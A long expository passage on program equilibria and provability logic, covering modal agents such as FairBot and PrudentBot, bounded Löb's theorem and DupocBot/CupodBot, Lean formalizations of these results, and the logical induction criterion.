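In the formal definition, an agent is a formula of PA with one free variable, and it plays against Y when someone puts Y's code number in place of the variable. It cooperates if the resulting sentence is true of the ordinary natural numbers. An agent X is a modal agent of rank k if there are modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ of lower rank and a formula φ such that, for every agent Z,

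PA ⊢ X(Z) ↔ φ(Z(X), Z(Y₁), …, Z(Yₙ)).

The formula φ may use "and", "or", "not", "if" and □, and each statement about what Z does must be inside a □. So a modal agent acts only on what is provable about how its opponent treats it and some simpler agents. FairBot has rank 0 because its formula mentions no third agent, while PrudentBot has rank 1 because its formula also mentions how the opponent treats DefectBot.

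To provably cooperate with FairBot but defect against CooperateBot, a modal agent has to consider how its opponent acts toward another agent. Barasz and colleagues prove that a rank 0 agent, which considers only how its opponent acts toward it, cooperates with CooperateBot if it provably cooperates with FairBot. If PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot, PA also proves that FairBot cooperates back. CooperateBot's cooperation is provable too, so the agent's formula receives the same input for both opponents and has no other input to distinguish them.

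CliqueBot is not a modal agent. It treats two programs differently if their code differs, even when PA proves that they always behave alike, and no modal agent does that.

The requirement about □ ensures that every match has exactly one outcome. If a program with no □ in its formula copied its opponent's action and played against itself, the equations would be p ↔ q and q ↔ p, which have two solutions. If its opponent instead always did the opposite of what it did, the equations would have no solution. Wiebe van der Hoek and colleagues had earlier studied programs that condition their actions on each other's output, and often found several solutions or none.

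With every statement inside a □, a fixed-point theorem of provability logic guarantees a solution. Löb's theorem shows that there is only one. Suppose p and p′ both solve the equation p ↔ φ(p). If PA proves that p and p′ are equivalent, replacing one by the other inside a □ makes no difference, so φ(p) and φ(p′) are equivalent, and therefore p and p′ are too. PA can follow this reasoning, so

PA ⊢ □(p ↔ p′) → (p ↔ p′),

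and Löb's theorem yields PA ⊢ p ↔ p′. Any two solutions are therefore provably equivalent.

For two modal agents X and Y, one can combine their formulas into a single equation for X(Y), after solving the matches against lower-ranked agents in the same way. The solution contains only □, ⊥ and the logical connectives. It is ⊤ (a fixed truth such as 0 = 0) for two FairBots, □⊥ for FairBot against DefectBot, and □□⊥ for PrudentBot against CooperateBot.

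### Working out a match on a Kripke frame

Interpreting formulas with □ on Kripke frames makes it possible to find these solutions without searching for proofs in PA. A Kripke frame is a set of "worlds" with an accessibility relation between them. The formula □φ is true at a world if φ is true at every world accessible from it. For matches between modal agents, it is enough to use the worlds 0, 1, 2 and so on, where each world can access all lower-numbered worlds. No world is accessible from world 0, so every formula of the form □φ is true there, even □⊥.

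Two lines of Python compute the match between two FairBots:

```
def p(n): return all(q(m) for m in range(n))  # first cooperates at n
def q(n): return all(p(m) for m in range(n))  # second cooperates at n
```

The functions call each other, like programs that simulate each other, but each call is for a lower-numbered world, so the calculation stops. At world 0 the range is empty, so both functions return True. At world 1 both depend only on world 0, so they return True again, and the same happens at every higher world.

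A formula □φ can change only once as the world number rises, from true to false. A match involves finitely many such formulas, and once none of them changes from one world to the next, none ever changes again. The settled values give the actual outcome. If PA is sound, □⊥, □□⊥ and so on are all false in ordinary arithmetic, and each is also false at high enough worlds.

This table gives the first program's action, C for cooperate and D for defect:

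| Match | Solution | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 onward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | ⊤ | C | C | C |
| FairBot against DefectBot | □⊥ | C | D | D |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | ⊤ | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | ⊤ | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | □□⊥ | C | C | D |
| Weakened PrudentBot against FairBot | □⊥ | C | D | D |

The last row shows again why PrudentBot needs PA+1. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at world 0, where everything counts as provable. The weakened PrudentBot requires FairBot to defect against DefectBot at every accessible world, and world 0 is accessible from all the others. The condition ¬□⊥ in the real PrudentBot's formula exempts world 0 from this requirement.

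The table also shows how strong a theory one needs to prove each outcome. PA proves an outcome if the action is the same at every world. Proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot requires PA+1, which excludes world 0. Proving that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot requires PA+2, which adds the assumption that PA+1 is consistent.

The step from worlds back to proofs relies on a completeness theorem for GL, the standard system of provability logic. If a formula is true at every world of every finite frame of the right kind, GL proves it, and PA then proves each arithmetical sentence of that form. Maggesi and Perini Brogi checked this theorem in HOL Light, another proof assistant, in *A formal proof of modal completeness for provability logic* (2021).

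### No best modal agent

PrudentBot does well against the programs above, but Barasz and colleagues could not find a useful sense in which it is the best modal agent. If two modal agents act differently against some modal agent, there is another modal agent that cooperates with the first and defects against the second. For example, TrollBot cooperates only with programs that it can prove cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against PrudentBot, which sensibly defects against DefectBot.

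WaitFairBot is slow to cooperate. It comes in versions numbered by K, and each defects at worlds 0 to K against every opponent. Above world K, it cooperates only if its opponent has cooperated at every accessible world from K upward. If a modal agent defects against DefectBot, then for large enough K it has also settled on defecting against WaitFairBot by world K, because WaitFairBot has behaved exactly like DefectBot up to that point. WaitFairBot then defects as well.

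A third example, JustBot, cooperates with any program that it can prove cooperates with FairBot. It behaves exactly as FairBot does against modal agents, so none of them can exploit it. But an ordinary program can exploit it by checking its opponent's code and cooperating only with FairBot. A theorem about modal opponents would not reveal this weakness.

### Modal agents in Lean

Two of the 2014 paper's authors wrote a program to check its results. Such a program can calculate who cooperates with whom, but it doesn't check the theorems that connect the calculation to provability in PA. A proof assistant can also check those theorems.

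The part of A. M. Berns's Lean library Formalized Agent Foundations (2026) on modal agents formalizes the agents of the 2014 paper with unbounded provability, according to *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026). It therefore has no proof lengths. It also has no evaluator, the component that specifies what a program does when it runs. Duclaux and colleagues call it the closest earlier work to their own Lean library, in which programs can do only a limited amount of proof search.

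A formal account of modal agents depends heavily on how it defines an agent. It can treat agents as modal formulas and prove the outcomes in GL, where FairBot's cooperation with itself is a short theorem about the equation p ↔ □p. It can instead follow the 2014 paper and define agents as formulas of arithmetic. That requires a provability formula, the derivability conditions and the diagonal lemma, which the Lean library *Foundation* already supplies. Either version could contain a theorem called `fairBot_cooperates`, but only the second would establish a result about PA without a further argument on paper.

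The definition of an outcome needs the same care. Barasz and colleagues define actions by truth in the natural numbers, so FairBot defects against DefectBot, as intended. It would also be natural to say that an agent takes an action if PA proves that it does, but then this match would have no outcome. PA cannot prove that FairBot defects, because that would require proving ¬□⊥, and it does not prove that FairBot cooperates either. A formalizer who chose provability could still prove that FairBot cooperates with itself, and might not notice the problem until the match against DefectBot.

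### What the definition idealizes

FairBot's proof search has no limit. Against DefectBot, the proof it searches for doesn't exist, so a real program that checked every possible proof would never stop. The definition counts this as defection. Barasz and colleagues call their move from programs to formulas a "bait-and-switch", but justify it by pointing out that Löb's theorem and their other tools have versions for proofs of bounded length. With suitable limits, they say, all their theorems hold for programs that do stop. Adding limits to PrudentBot takes some care. As Duclaux and colleagues observe, the original can use a stronger theory to prove that another program's search fails, whereas a bounded program can only use a larger budget.

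In the November 2026 post *From modal agents to simultaneous proof search*, the LessWrong user transhumanist_atom_understander dislikes the "otherwise defect" branch because any real search needs a point at which to give up. The author tries a program that searches for proofs of "I should cooperate" and "I should defect" at the same time and acts on whichever it finds first. In the version worked out in the post, "I should cooperate" means that there is a proof that the opponent cooperates. The program defects if it finds a proof that it will itself cooperate, which can happen only if the theory is inconsistent. The program therefore cooperates or runs forever, as FairBot does without a cut-off, and the author reports the idea as a dead end. This failed attempt suggests that the default branch is hard to avoid, though it doesn't show that no such program could work.

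Another problem with representing an agent's action as a sentence of arithmetic is that some sentences are undecidable. An agent could cooperate if and only if some very strong theory is consistent, and then none of the theories PA, PA+1, PA+2 and so on would settle whether it cooperates. Barasz and colleagues reply that the behavior they care about does not require such agents, since FairBot and PrudentBot have finite versions that always return an answer. This is a good defense of their examples, but a real system's behavior may depend on its hardware or on data it has yet to receive, and then there may be no sentence of arithmetic that describes what it will do.

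Barasz and colleagues consider perfect access to source code their most artificial assumption. They claim only that a decision theory can lead rational agents to cooperate, not that rational agents will do so in practice. They think people's ability to read one another resembles the model only very slightly. Governments and corporations may resemble it more closely, though Barasz and colleagues doubt that the results apply to them in any simple way.

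Duclaux and colleagues prove that this assumption matters. If each player can always switch to a program that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent, then program equilibria in which neither player randomizes have the same outcomes as in the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. Today's AI agents may well be in this position, since an agent can often query another company's model without seeing its weights. For this reason, Ondras argues in *Lean-Verified Handshake* that opaque agents built on language models cannot use methods that require them to read each other's code, and proposes routing all the agents through a wrapper that makes their commitments binding.

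The agents' definitions do not include payoffs. FairBot's formula would be the same in a game where mutual cooperation was the worst result, and FairBot would still cooperate with itself. Only the people who choose which program to submit consider the payoffs. The 2014 paper does not directly defend this omission, and it lists games with several attractive outcomes as an open problem. FairBot and PrudentBot have natural counterparts in such games, but when those counterparts meet, they still face a bargaining problem that the theory does not solve.

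The choice between FairBot and PrudentBot is a judgment about payoffs. Barasz and colleagues argue for PrudentBot with the example of a person who has a cold and would rather stay at home than infect friends. The virus could have mutated and put its host in the hospital, with a chance of a wider outbreak, but it did not. Formally, the virus plays the part of CooperateBot, but nobody thinks the patient should cooperate in return by going out and spreading it. Barasz and colleagues add that the case would be different if viruses could predict their hosts' behavior and respond to it.

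The LessWrong author still finds PrudentBot's form "weird" and cites it as one reason for calling the results a disappointment. PrudentBot's designers, rather than PrudentBot itself, worked out that exploiting CooperateBot yields 3 and cooperating yields 2, and they put the conclusion into the formula as a test against DefectBot.

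## Cooperation by bounded proof search: how the encoding decides the result

A bounded version of FairBot cooperates if some proof of at most k symbols shows that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. This program always stops, and two copies of it still cooperate if k is large enough. But the proof that they cooperate depends on details that didn't matter when the search had no limit, such as how many symbols it takes to write the number k. Some results change with the encoding of numbers, actions or programs, and a few depend on an open problem about the lengths of proofs.

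### Löb's theorem with a limit on length

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for such programs, and a journal published it in 2019. Let S be PA or an extension of it, and write □[n]φ for the sentence "φ has a proof in S of at most n symbols". Let p(k) be a formula about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. In a realistic proof system, that means faster than any multiple of log k. The theorem is that if

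S ⊢ for all k, □[f(k)]p(k) → p(k),

then there is a number k₀ such that

S ⊢ for all k > k₀, p(k).

The proof is the ten-line proof of Löb's theorem with the lengths added. In the case f(k) = k, it runs as follows.

1. A form of the diagonal lemma supplies a formula ψ such that, for all k, S ⊢ ψ(k) ↔ (□[√k]ψ(k) → p(k)).
2. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of at most √k symbols. S can check that proof at a cost proportional to its length, and so prove □[√k]ψ(k). With ψ(k) and line 1, this yields a proof of p(k) whose length is some multiple of √k. For large k, that is less than k.
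3. So for large k, □[√k]ψ(k) implies □[k]p(k), which implies p(k) by the theorem's hypothesis. By line 1, ψ(k) is equivalent to this implication, so S has a single proof that ψ(k) holds for all large k.
4. That proof has a fixed length. Applying it to a particular k adds about log k symbols, enough to write k in binary. For large k the total is below √k, so □[√k]ψ(k) holds.
5. By line 3, p(k) holds too.

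S can carry out all this reasoning itself, so it proves p(k) for every large k.

Line 2 relies on an assumption about how much work it takes to check a proof inside S. This assumption is internal necessitation with lengths attached, the same condition that Bailitis had to leave unproved in Coq. Critch argued that work proportional to the proof's length was a reasonable assumption for real theorem provers, but did not prove it for a particular system.

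Line 4 relies on binary numerals. Textbook arithmetic writes 5 as SSSSS0, with one S for each step up from zero. In that notation the number k takes more than k symbols, and so does any sentence that mentions a program with budget k. No proof of such a sentence could fit within the budget, so the budgeted FairBot would defect against every opponent, including CooperateBot, however large k was.

### DupocBot and CupodBot

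*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) calls the budgeted program DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and later work calls it DupocBot. Let p(k) be the sentence "DupocBot(k) cooperates with DupocBot(k)". If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, the search finds it and the program cooperates. So □[k]p(k) → p(k) follows from the program's code, and S can prove it for all k at once. By the bounded theorem, p(k) holds for every k above some threshold.

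Critch and colleagues asked around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, and about 95% wrongly guessed that the search would find no proof and the program would defect. They usually reasoned that the first program would have to prove that the second proves that the first proves something, and so on, which no finite proof could contain. The formula ψ avoids this regress by referring to itself.

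The two programs don't have to be copies or have equal budgets. Critch also proved that any two programs cooperate if each does so whenever there is a short enough proof that its opponent will, provided both budgets are large enough. The limit on proof length has to grow with the length of the opponent's code, because a proof about a program must at least name it.

CupodBot(k), the mirror image of DupocBot(k), cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent will defect. If S is sound, CupodBot(k) never exploits its opponent, since it defects only against programs that defect. As in the unbounded case, two CupodBots with large k defect against each other.

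### Two formalizations in Lean

Two papers from 2026 formalize this theory in Lean. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, covers nine programs, which make 45 pairs counting each program against itself. People wrote a proof of the outcome for each pair by hand. An AI pipeline that turns a strategy described in English into a checked theorem then proved 40 of the 45 again without help. The handwritten results can be used to check the pipeline's output, but a new strategy would have no such results, so someone would have to compare the Lean program with the English description.

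Duclaux and colleagues published the larger library in November. It has about 159,000 lines and some 11,000 theorems and lemmas, contains no `sorry`, and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. The researchers designed the definitions, statements and overall structure, and AI agents built on Claude models wrote most of the code in about two months. Both teams describe their work as the first of its kind. The November paper does not cite the ICML paper, and it is unclear whether the teams overlap.

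Duclaux and colleagues covered twelve programs, which make 78 pairs. They decided 69 of these. For each of the other nine, they proved a conditional theorem, which gives one outcome if a certain short proof exists and another if it doesn't.

More than half of the code, about 96,000 lines, proves that if S has a proof of a sentence that is n symbols long, then S can also prove that such a proof exists, and the length of this second proof is bounded by a degree-16 polynomial in n. This bound is much weaker than the one Critch assumed, which was proportional to n, but it suffices because the argument applies it only to proofs whose length is a power of log k. Until the agents proved the bound, the library's result that DupocBot cooperates with itself was also conditional.

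The developers list ten definitions that a reader has to accept:

| Definition | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Language and theory | Arithmetic with two extra constants for the actions, and an axiom about them |
| Proof length | How many symbols a proof counts as having |
| Bounded provability | The formula □[k] |
| Program codes | Which number stands for which program |
| Names of programs | How a sentence refers to a program |
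| Names of formulas | How a sentence refers to another sentence inside □[k] |
| Templates | The form of a hypothesis, with gaps to fill in |
| Guard | The exact sentence whose proof a program looks for |
| Substitution | Who counts as "me" and "my opponent" inside a simulation |
| Evaluator | Which action a program takes |

These ten definitions depend on the *Foundation* library's definitions of arithmetic and proof, so the full trusted base is somewhat larger, though still tiny compared with the proofs. The researchers' choices in defining the theory, proof length and program names decide the match between DupocBot and CupodBot, even though most of the ten definitions look like bookkeeping.

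The definition of a program also limits what "every opponent" means. In this library, a program is an expression in a small language with ten basic constructions, such as taking a fixed action, searching for a proof or simulating the opponent. Critch and colleagues had criticized earlier work for inventing a special language, and meant their theorems to cover programs in any language. A Lean theorem that no opponent can exploit DupocBot covers only opponents written in the library's small language. The informal argument for that result uses only the soundness of S, so it should extend to other programs, but Lean did not check that extension.

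### DupocBot against CupodBot

DupocBot cooperates with CupodBot if it finds a proof that CupodBot cooperates. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that DupocBot defects. Soundness rules out the outcome in which DupocBot cooperates and CupodBot defects. Löb's theorem does not help determine which of the other three outcomes occurs, since neither program searches for a proof of something that its own success would bring about.

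If the programs could search proofs of any length, the numbered-worlds calculation for modal agents would determine the result of the match. At world 0 everything counts as provable, so DupocBot cooperates and CupodBot defects. At every higher world, each program's condition fails because of what happens at world 0, so the result settles with DupocBot defecting and CupodBot cooperating. Each of these outcomes is equivalent to the consistency of S, which S cannot prove.

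This reasoning fails when proof length is limited. For any particular k, S can prove that no proof of at most k symbols ends in a contradiction, because there are only finitely many to check. One of the programs might therefore find a short proof that the other's search fails. Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, but listed the match as an open problem. They considered a symmetry argument that the two should act in opposite ways, because exchanging the two actions turns each program into the other. But they wrote that the exchange doesn't apply inside the proof checker, which might treat the letters C and D differently.

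Duclaux and colleagues solved the problem for a proof system built to make the symmetry exact. The system is PA with two new constants, one for each action, and an axiom stating that one constant is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. The proof has five steps, in which X′ is the program X with the two actions swapped throughout, including in the sentences X tries to prove.

1. Exchange the two constants everywhere in a proof. The result is also a proof, and it has the same length.
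2. Exchange them in the sentence "X takes action a against Y". The result is the sentence "X′ takes the other action against Y′".
3. By steps 1 and 2, a search by X succeeds exactly when the corresponding search by X′ does. So if X takes an action against Y, then X′ takes the other action against Y′.
4. DupocBot′ is CupodBot, and CupodBot′ is DupocBot. By step 3, whatever DupocBot does against CupodBot, CupodBot does the opposite against DupocBot.
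5. So one of them cooperates and the other defects. DupocBot cannot be the one that cooperates, because then it would have a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and S proves only true sentences.

DupocBot therefore defects and CupodBot cooperates. Unlike DupocBot's cooperation with itself, this holds for every k.

### What happens without each choice

Step 1 requires a measure of proof length that counts every symbol as one. Suppose the system instead measured length in characters and wrote the actions as `C` and `DEFECT`. Exchanging them could make a proof that just fits the budget too long. DupocBot's search might then succeed while CupodBot's corresponding search ran out of budget, and step 3 would fail.

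Step 1 also requires the axiom about the constants to appear in both orders. The exchange turns "either C is 0 and D is 1, or C is 1 and D is 0" into "either D is 0 and C is 1, or D is 1 and C is 0", which is equivalent but is a different string of symbols. If only the first were an axiom, a proof that used it would need a few extra lines after the exchange, and again might no longer fit within the length bound. If the axiom instead fixed C as 0 and D as 1, the exchange would turn it into a false statement, and the exchanged proof would not be a proof at all.

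Step 2 depends on how sentences name programs. Arithmetic can refer to a program only through its code number, and an ordinary numeral for that number contains neither action constant. Exchanging the constants in "CupodBot cooperates with DupocBot" would therefore produce "CupodBot defects against DupocBot", but the argument requires "DupocBot defects against CupodBot". The library avoids this by building each name from the smaller of two code numbers, the program's own and its mirror image's, followed by the two action constants in an order that shows which of the two programs the name refers to. Exchanging the constants reverses the order, so the name of DupocBot becomes the name of CupodBot.

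If any one of these choices is dropped, the five-step argument fails, but the outcome may stay the same. For this match, a shorter argument works without exact lengths. The axiom leaves open which constant is 0, so whatever S proves must be true on both readings. On the second reading, the library's sentence for "CupodBot cooperates with DupocBot" means "DupocBot defects against CupodBot". If DupocBot found a proof of that sentence, it would have to defect, but finding the proof makes it cooperate. It therefore finds no proof and defects. By the same reasoning, CupodBot finds no proof that DupocBot defects, so it cooperates. This argument still works if the measure of length is lopsided or the axiom is stated in only one order. The exact version of step 1 is needed for the general theorem about all programs and their mirror images.

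Dropping the special names does much more damage. Suppose someone kept the axiom but named programs by ordinary numerals. "CooperateBot cooperates with DupocBot" would then mean on one reading that CooperateBot's output is 0, and on the other that it is 1. The sentence can't be true on both readings, so S could not prove it, or any other sentence about which action a program takes. DupocBot would defect against everyone, including CooperateBot, and would no longer cooperate with itself. CupodBot would cooperate with everyone. The result of DupocBot against CupodBot would be the same as before, but for the uninteresting reason that S could not prove what either program does.

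A more conventional system would fix C as 0 and D as 1 and use ordinary numerals. DupocBot cooperates with itself in that system by Critch's theorem, but neither argument above establishes the outcome of its match against CupodBot. The conjecture may well be true there too. Duclaux and colleagues claim it only for their own system, but the theorem's name in Lean, `outcome_DupocBot_vs_CupodBot`, does not include that restriction.

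### Nine matches that depend on an open problem

The difficulty in all nine undecided pairs is that one program takes an action because its search failed, and the other has to prove this within its own budget.

A program cannot always prove what it will do within its own search limit. AntiBot searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If such a proof existed, AntiBot would find it and cooperate, so the proof system S would have proved something false. Assuming S is sound, the search therefore fails and AntiBot defects. The statement that it defects is true but has no proof of at most k symbols. This is a bounded version of Gödel's argument, and it shows that proving that a search failed can take more symbols than the search allowed.

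CupodTrollBot, one of the programs that cause trouble in an actual match, defects if it can prove that its opponent's code is exactly CupodBot's, and otherwise cooperates. Against DupocBot that statement is false, so CupodTrollBot finds no proof and cooperates at every budget. DupocBot searches for a proof of this cooperation. But if S had a short proof of a contradiction, it would also have a short proof that DupocBot's code is CupodBot's. To prove that CupodTrollBot's search fails, DupocBot therefore has to prove, using only k symbols, that S has no proof of a contradiction up to about k symbols long.

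S proves this kind of consistency for each particular length n. Friedman and Pudlák showed that the proof must have at least n^ε symbols for some ε above zero, a weak requirement if ε is small. Whether about n symbols are enough is an open problem. If they are not, DupocBot defects against CupodTrollBot. If DupocBot finds its proof, both cooperate. DupocBot would certainly find a proof if its budget were large enough to go through every string of up to k symbols and reject each one, but the library gives both programs the same k.

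All nine pairs involve either DupocBot or CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. One of them, CupodBot against CIMCIC, is another open problem from the 2022 paper. Critch and colleagues had narrowed it to three possible outcomes. The Lean theorem states which proofs would have to exist for each outcome. The problem is now a question about proof lengths, but it is still unsolved.

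In their main table of outcomes, Duclaux and colleagues assume that the short proofs do not exist, and they mark the nine entries that depend on this. Copying the table without the marks would present these conditional results as established. The assumption is only a reporting convention, and no Lean theorem relies on it. They also repeat their analysis under the opposite assumption, including the experiments on how transparency affects collusion.

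The convention matters for PrudentBot, which also checks how its opponent treats DefectBot. Critch and colleagues had asked whether a version with limited proof search exists. The Lean library contains one, which uses the same budget k for both searches, but nobody knows whether it cooperates like the original. If the short proofs exist, it cooperates with itself and with DupocBot, as the original does with itself and FairBot. If they don't, it defects against both, like the weakened PrudentBot.

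### DIMCID, which always defects

The work in Lean also led to a correction. Critch and colleagues define DIMCID, for "defect if my cooperation implies defection", to preempt exploitation. It looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", defects if it finds one, and cooperates otherwise. In Example 5.3(a), they ask what happens when DIMCID meets CooperateBot, label the question easy, and answer in a footnote, without a proof, that both cooperate. This seems obvious, since CooperateBot never defects.

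It is wrong for large k. In logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, so DIMCID can make the conditional it tries to prove true by defecting. That conditional is equivalent to "DIMCID defects or the opponent defects".

1. DIMCID defects exactly when "p or q" has a proof of at most k symbols.
2. A proof of p becomes a proof of "p or q" with a few more symbols. So if p has a proof of at most k/2 symbols and k is large, DIMCID finds what it is looking for and defects.
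3. S can prove this, so □[k/2]p → p holds for all large k, and p follows by the bounded Löb theorem.

The argument doesn't depend on the opponent's behavior. For each opponent, DIMCID defects once the budget is large enough, just as DefectBot would. This also settles another open problem from the same paper, the outcome of DupocBot against DIMCID. For large k, DupocBot can't find a proof that DIMCID cooperates, because that is false, so both defect.

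The refutation uses only what was already in the 2022 paper. A few lines after the example, the paper applies the same theorem to DIMCID against itself and correctly concludes that both copies defect. A careful reader could have found the mistake by hand, but a proof assistant requires a proof of every outcome, including those that seem obvious.

The mistake in the footnote also reveals a problem with the definition. Someone who wants to preempt exploitation asks how the other side would respond to cooperation, even if they end up defecting. DIMCID's condition is a material conditional, which is true whenever DIMCID defects. Lean can check that the program always defects, but the reader has to notice that this does not preempt exploitation in any useful sense, because the program gives up mutual cooperation with partners that would never have exploited it.

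### How large is "sufficiently large"?

DupocBot's defection against DefectBot and its result against CupodBot hold for every k, because they rely only on soundness. Its cooperation with itself, and even with CooperateBot, holds "for all sufficiently large k", and nobody has computed how large k must be in either case. The library proves the CooperateBot result with Gödel's completeness theorem, which guarantees that S has the required proof but gives no bound on its length.

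The threshold can matter in simple cases. Critch and colleagues note that CupodBot with a budget of 10 characters cooperates with DefectBot, because no proof that DefectBot defects is that short. They judge that with a budget of a billion characters it would certainly find a proof and defect. They give no such estimate for DupocBot against itself.

The degree-16 bound suggests how large a budget the proof method could require. Suppose, generously, that the relevant proofs had only log₂ k symbols and that checking one took exactly the 16th power of its length. Checking would stay within the budget k only once k exceeded about 3 × 10³². The true threshold could be far lower, since the bound is only what the researchers could prove. But the theorem does not show that DupocBot cooperates with itself at a budget of a billion, or at any other specific budget.

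Nobody runs these programs. The search in the 2022 paper goes through strings made from a set of 100 printable characters, in alphabetical order. With a budget of 10 characters there are about 10²⁰ strings, which would take about 3,000 years to check at a billion per second. The evaluator in the Lean library is defined so that a search succeeds if a proof of the right length exists, and the researchers prove whether one does instead of having the evaluator search for it.

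Critch and colleagues note that the order of the search makes no difference to their theorem. If both programs tried the right proof first, they would cooperate in a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues conjecture that this could work on an ordinary computer with the help of a proof assistant, and list it as an open problem. But a clever order helps only when there is a proof to find. Against DefectBot, DupocBot has to reject every string up to its limit before it may defect. A practical version would have to give up sooner, and then its code would no longer guarantee the premise that it cooperates whenever a proof of at most k symbols exists. Someone would have to prove a new premise for its actual search before applying Löb's theorem.

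## Logical induction: what the criterion says and what it does not secure

FairBot and its bounded versions act on a proof, or on the failure to find one. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, suggests logical induction for agents that must act before the proof search ends. Such an agent would assign a probability to "my opponent will cooperate" and revise it as more theorems were proved.

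Ordinary probability theory does not allow for doubt about whether a theorem is true. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. In arithmetic, "1 + 1 = 2" implies every theorem, so a reasoner who obeys the rule is as sure of the hardest theorem as of 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces the usual requirements with a weaker one that a computer program can meet. Many attractive properties follow from it, but they hold only in the long run, and nobody can say in general how long that is.

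### Prices, traders and plausible worlds

The criterion applies to a reasoner that publishes a probability for every sentence every day. It treats each probability as a price. A share in φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner has to buy or sell any number of shares at its own price. The definition has five parts:

- **Deductive process:** a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, D₁, D₂ and so on, each containing the one before. For example, Dₙ might hold every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.
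- **Market:** a computable sequence P₁, P₂ and so on, where Pₙ gives every sentence a rational price from 0 to 1.
- **Trader:** a sequence of strategies, one for each day. The strategy for day n states how many shares of certain sentences to buy or sell, as a continuous function of the prices up to and including that day. A trader is efficiently computable if a program can write down the strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.
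- **Plausible world:** an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything in Dₙ true. PA may refute it later.
- **Exploitation:** a trader exploits the market if its net worth has a lower limit but no upper limit, counting every day and every world plausible on that day.

A market is a logical inductor over a deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

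PA can prove "φ or ψ" for some sentences φ and ψ without being able to prove either one. Suppose the market always prices φ at 20 cents and ψ at 30 cents, a trader buys one share of each every day, and "φ or ψ" enters the deductive process on day 4.

| Day | Total paid | Net worth in the worst plausible world | Net worth in the best plausible world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | −$0.50 | $1.50 |
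| 3 | $1.50 | −$1.50 | $4.50 |
| 4 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $6.00 |
| 10 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $15.00 |

Through day 3, both sentences could be false. From day 4 on, at least one share in each pair is worth $1 in every plausible world. The trader's net worth never falls below −$1.50 and rises without limit, so the trader exploits the market even though the deductive process never settles which sentence is true.

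A trader that buys a share of an undecidable sentence for 50 cents every day does not exploit the market, because its worst case falls without limit. But if the price starts at 50 cents and halves every day, the trader spends less than $1 in all, while its best case grows by almost $1 a day. This counts as exploitation even though no share ever pays out. A logical inductor therefore can't let the price of a sentence sink to zero unless the theory refutes it.

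### Building a market that no trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor. They build one from three routines.

The first, MarketMaker, takes a single trader's strategy for the day and searches for prices at which that trader can gain almost nothing. To show that such prices exist, we can adjust each share's price by adding the number of those shares the trader would buy at the current prices, or subtracting the number it would sell, and cutting off the result at 0 and 1. This adjustment is continuous because the strategy is. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, every continuous map from a cube to itself has a fixed point, so the adjustment leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only shares priced at $1 and sells only shares priced at $0, so it makes no profit in any world.

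Trading strategies have to be continuous to guarantee that a fixed point exists. For example, a trader that buys 0.5 − p shares when the price is p has its fixed point at 50 cents, where it does nothing. If it instead bought a whole share below 50 cents and sold a whole share otherwise, there would be no fixed point.

The fixed point may be irrational, so MarketMaker searches through lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n. These gains total at most $1 over all days.

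The second routine, Budgeter, scales down a trader's orders so that the trader can never lose more than b dollars in any plausible world. It does not change the orders if the trader's losses would have stayed below b anyway.

The third, TradingFirm, combines all efficiently computable traders into one. No program can determine in general which programs run in polynomial time, so TradingFirm lists pairs of a program and a polynomial and cuts off each program when it exceeds the time its polynomial allows. Trader k joins on day k, and its version with budget b gets weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. Together, the weighted versions can lose at most $2. If any version exploits the market, its weighted winnings eventually outgrow that loss, so TradingFirm exploits the market too.

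The algorithm runs MarketMaker against TradingFirm every day. TradingFirm can gain at most $1 in total, so it doesn't exploit the market, and neither does any efficiently computable trader.

### Proving a property by building a trader

The other theorems in the paper follow from the criterion, whatever algorithm produced the prices. *e roi lemma* explains the general method of proof, which is to suppose that the market lacks a property and then construct a trader that profits without limit at bounded risk.

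To show that prices converge, suppose the price of φ keeps dropping below 40 cents and rising above 60. A trader can buy at the low price and sell at the high one, gaining at least 20 cents per share each time. The trader has to phase in its orders, because a sudden switch at 40 cents would not be continuous. It also has to hold no more than one share at a time. Otherwise it might buy 10 shares before the first recovery, 100 before the second and 1,000 before the third, and its potential losses would have no limit.

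The best-known property is provability induction. If a program can efficiently write out a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂ and so on, and all of them are theorems, then the price of φₙ on day n tends to $1. For example, suppose a very slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but PA cannot prove this in general. PA can prove it for each input n, because the program's run on n can be written out as a proof, but that run may take far longer than n days. The day-n price of the sentence "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" still tends to $1.

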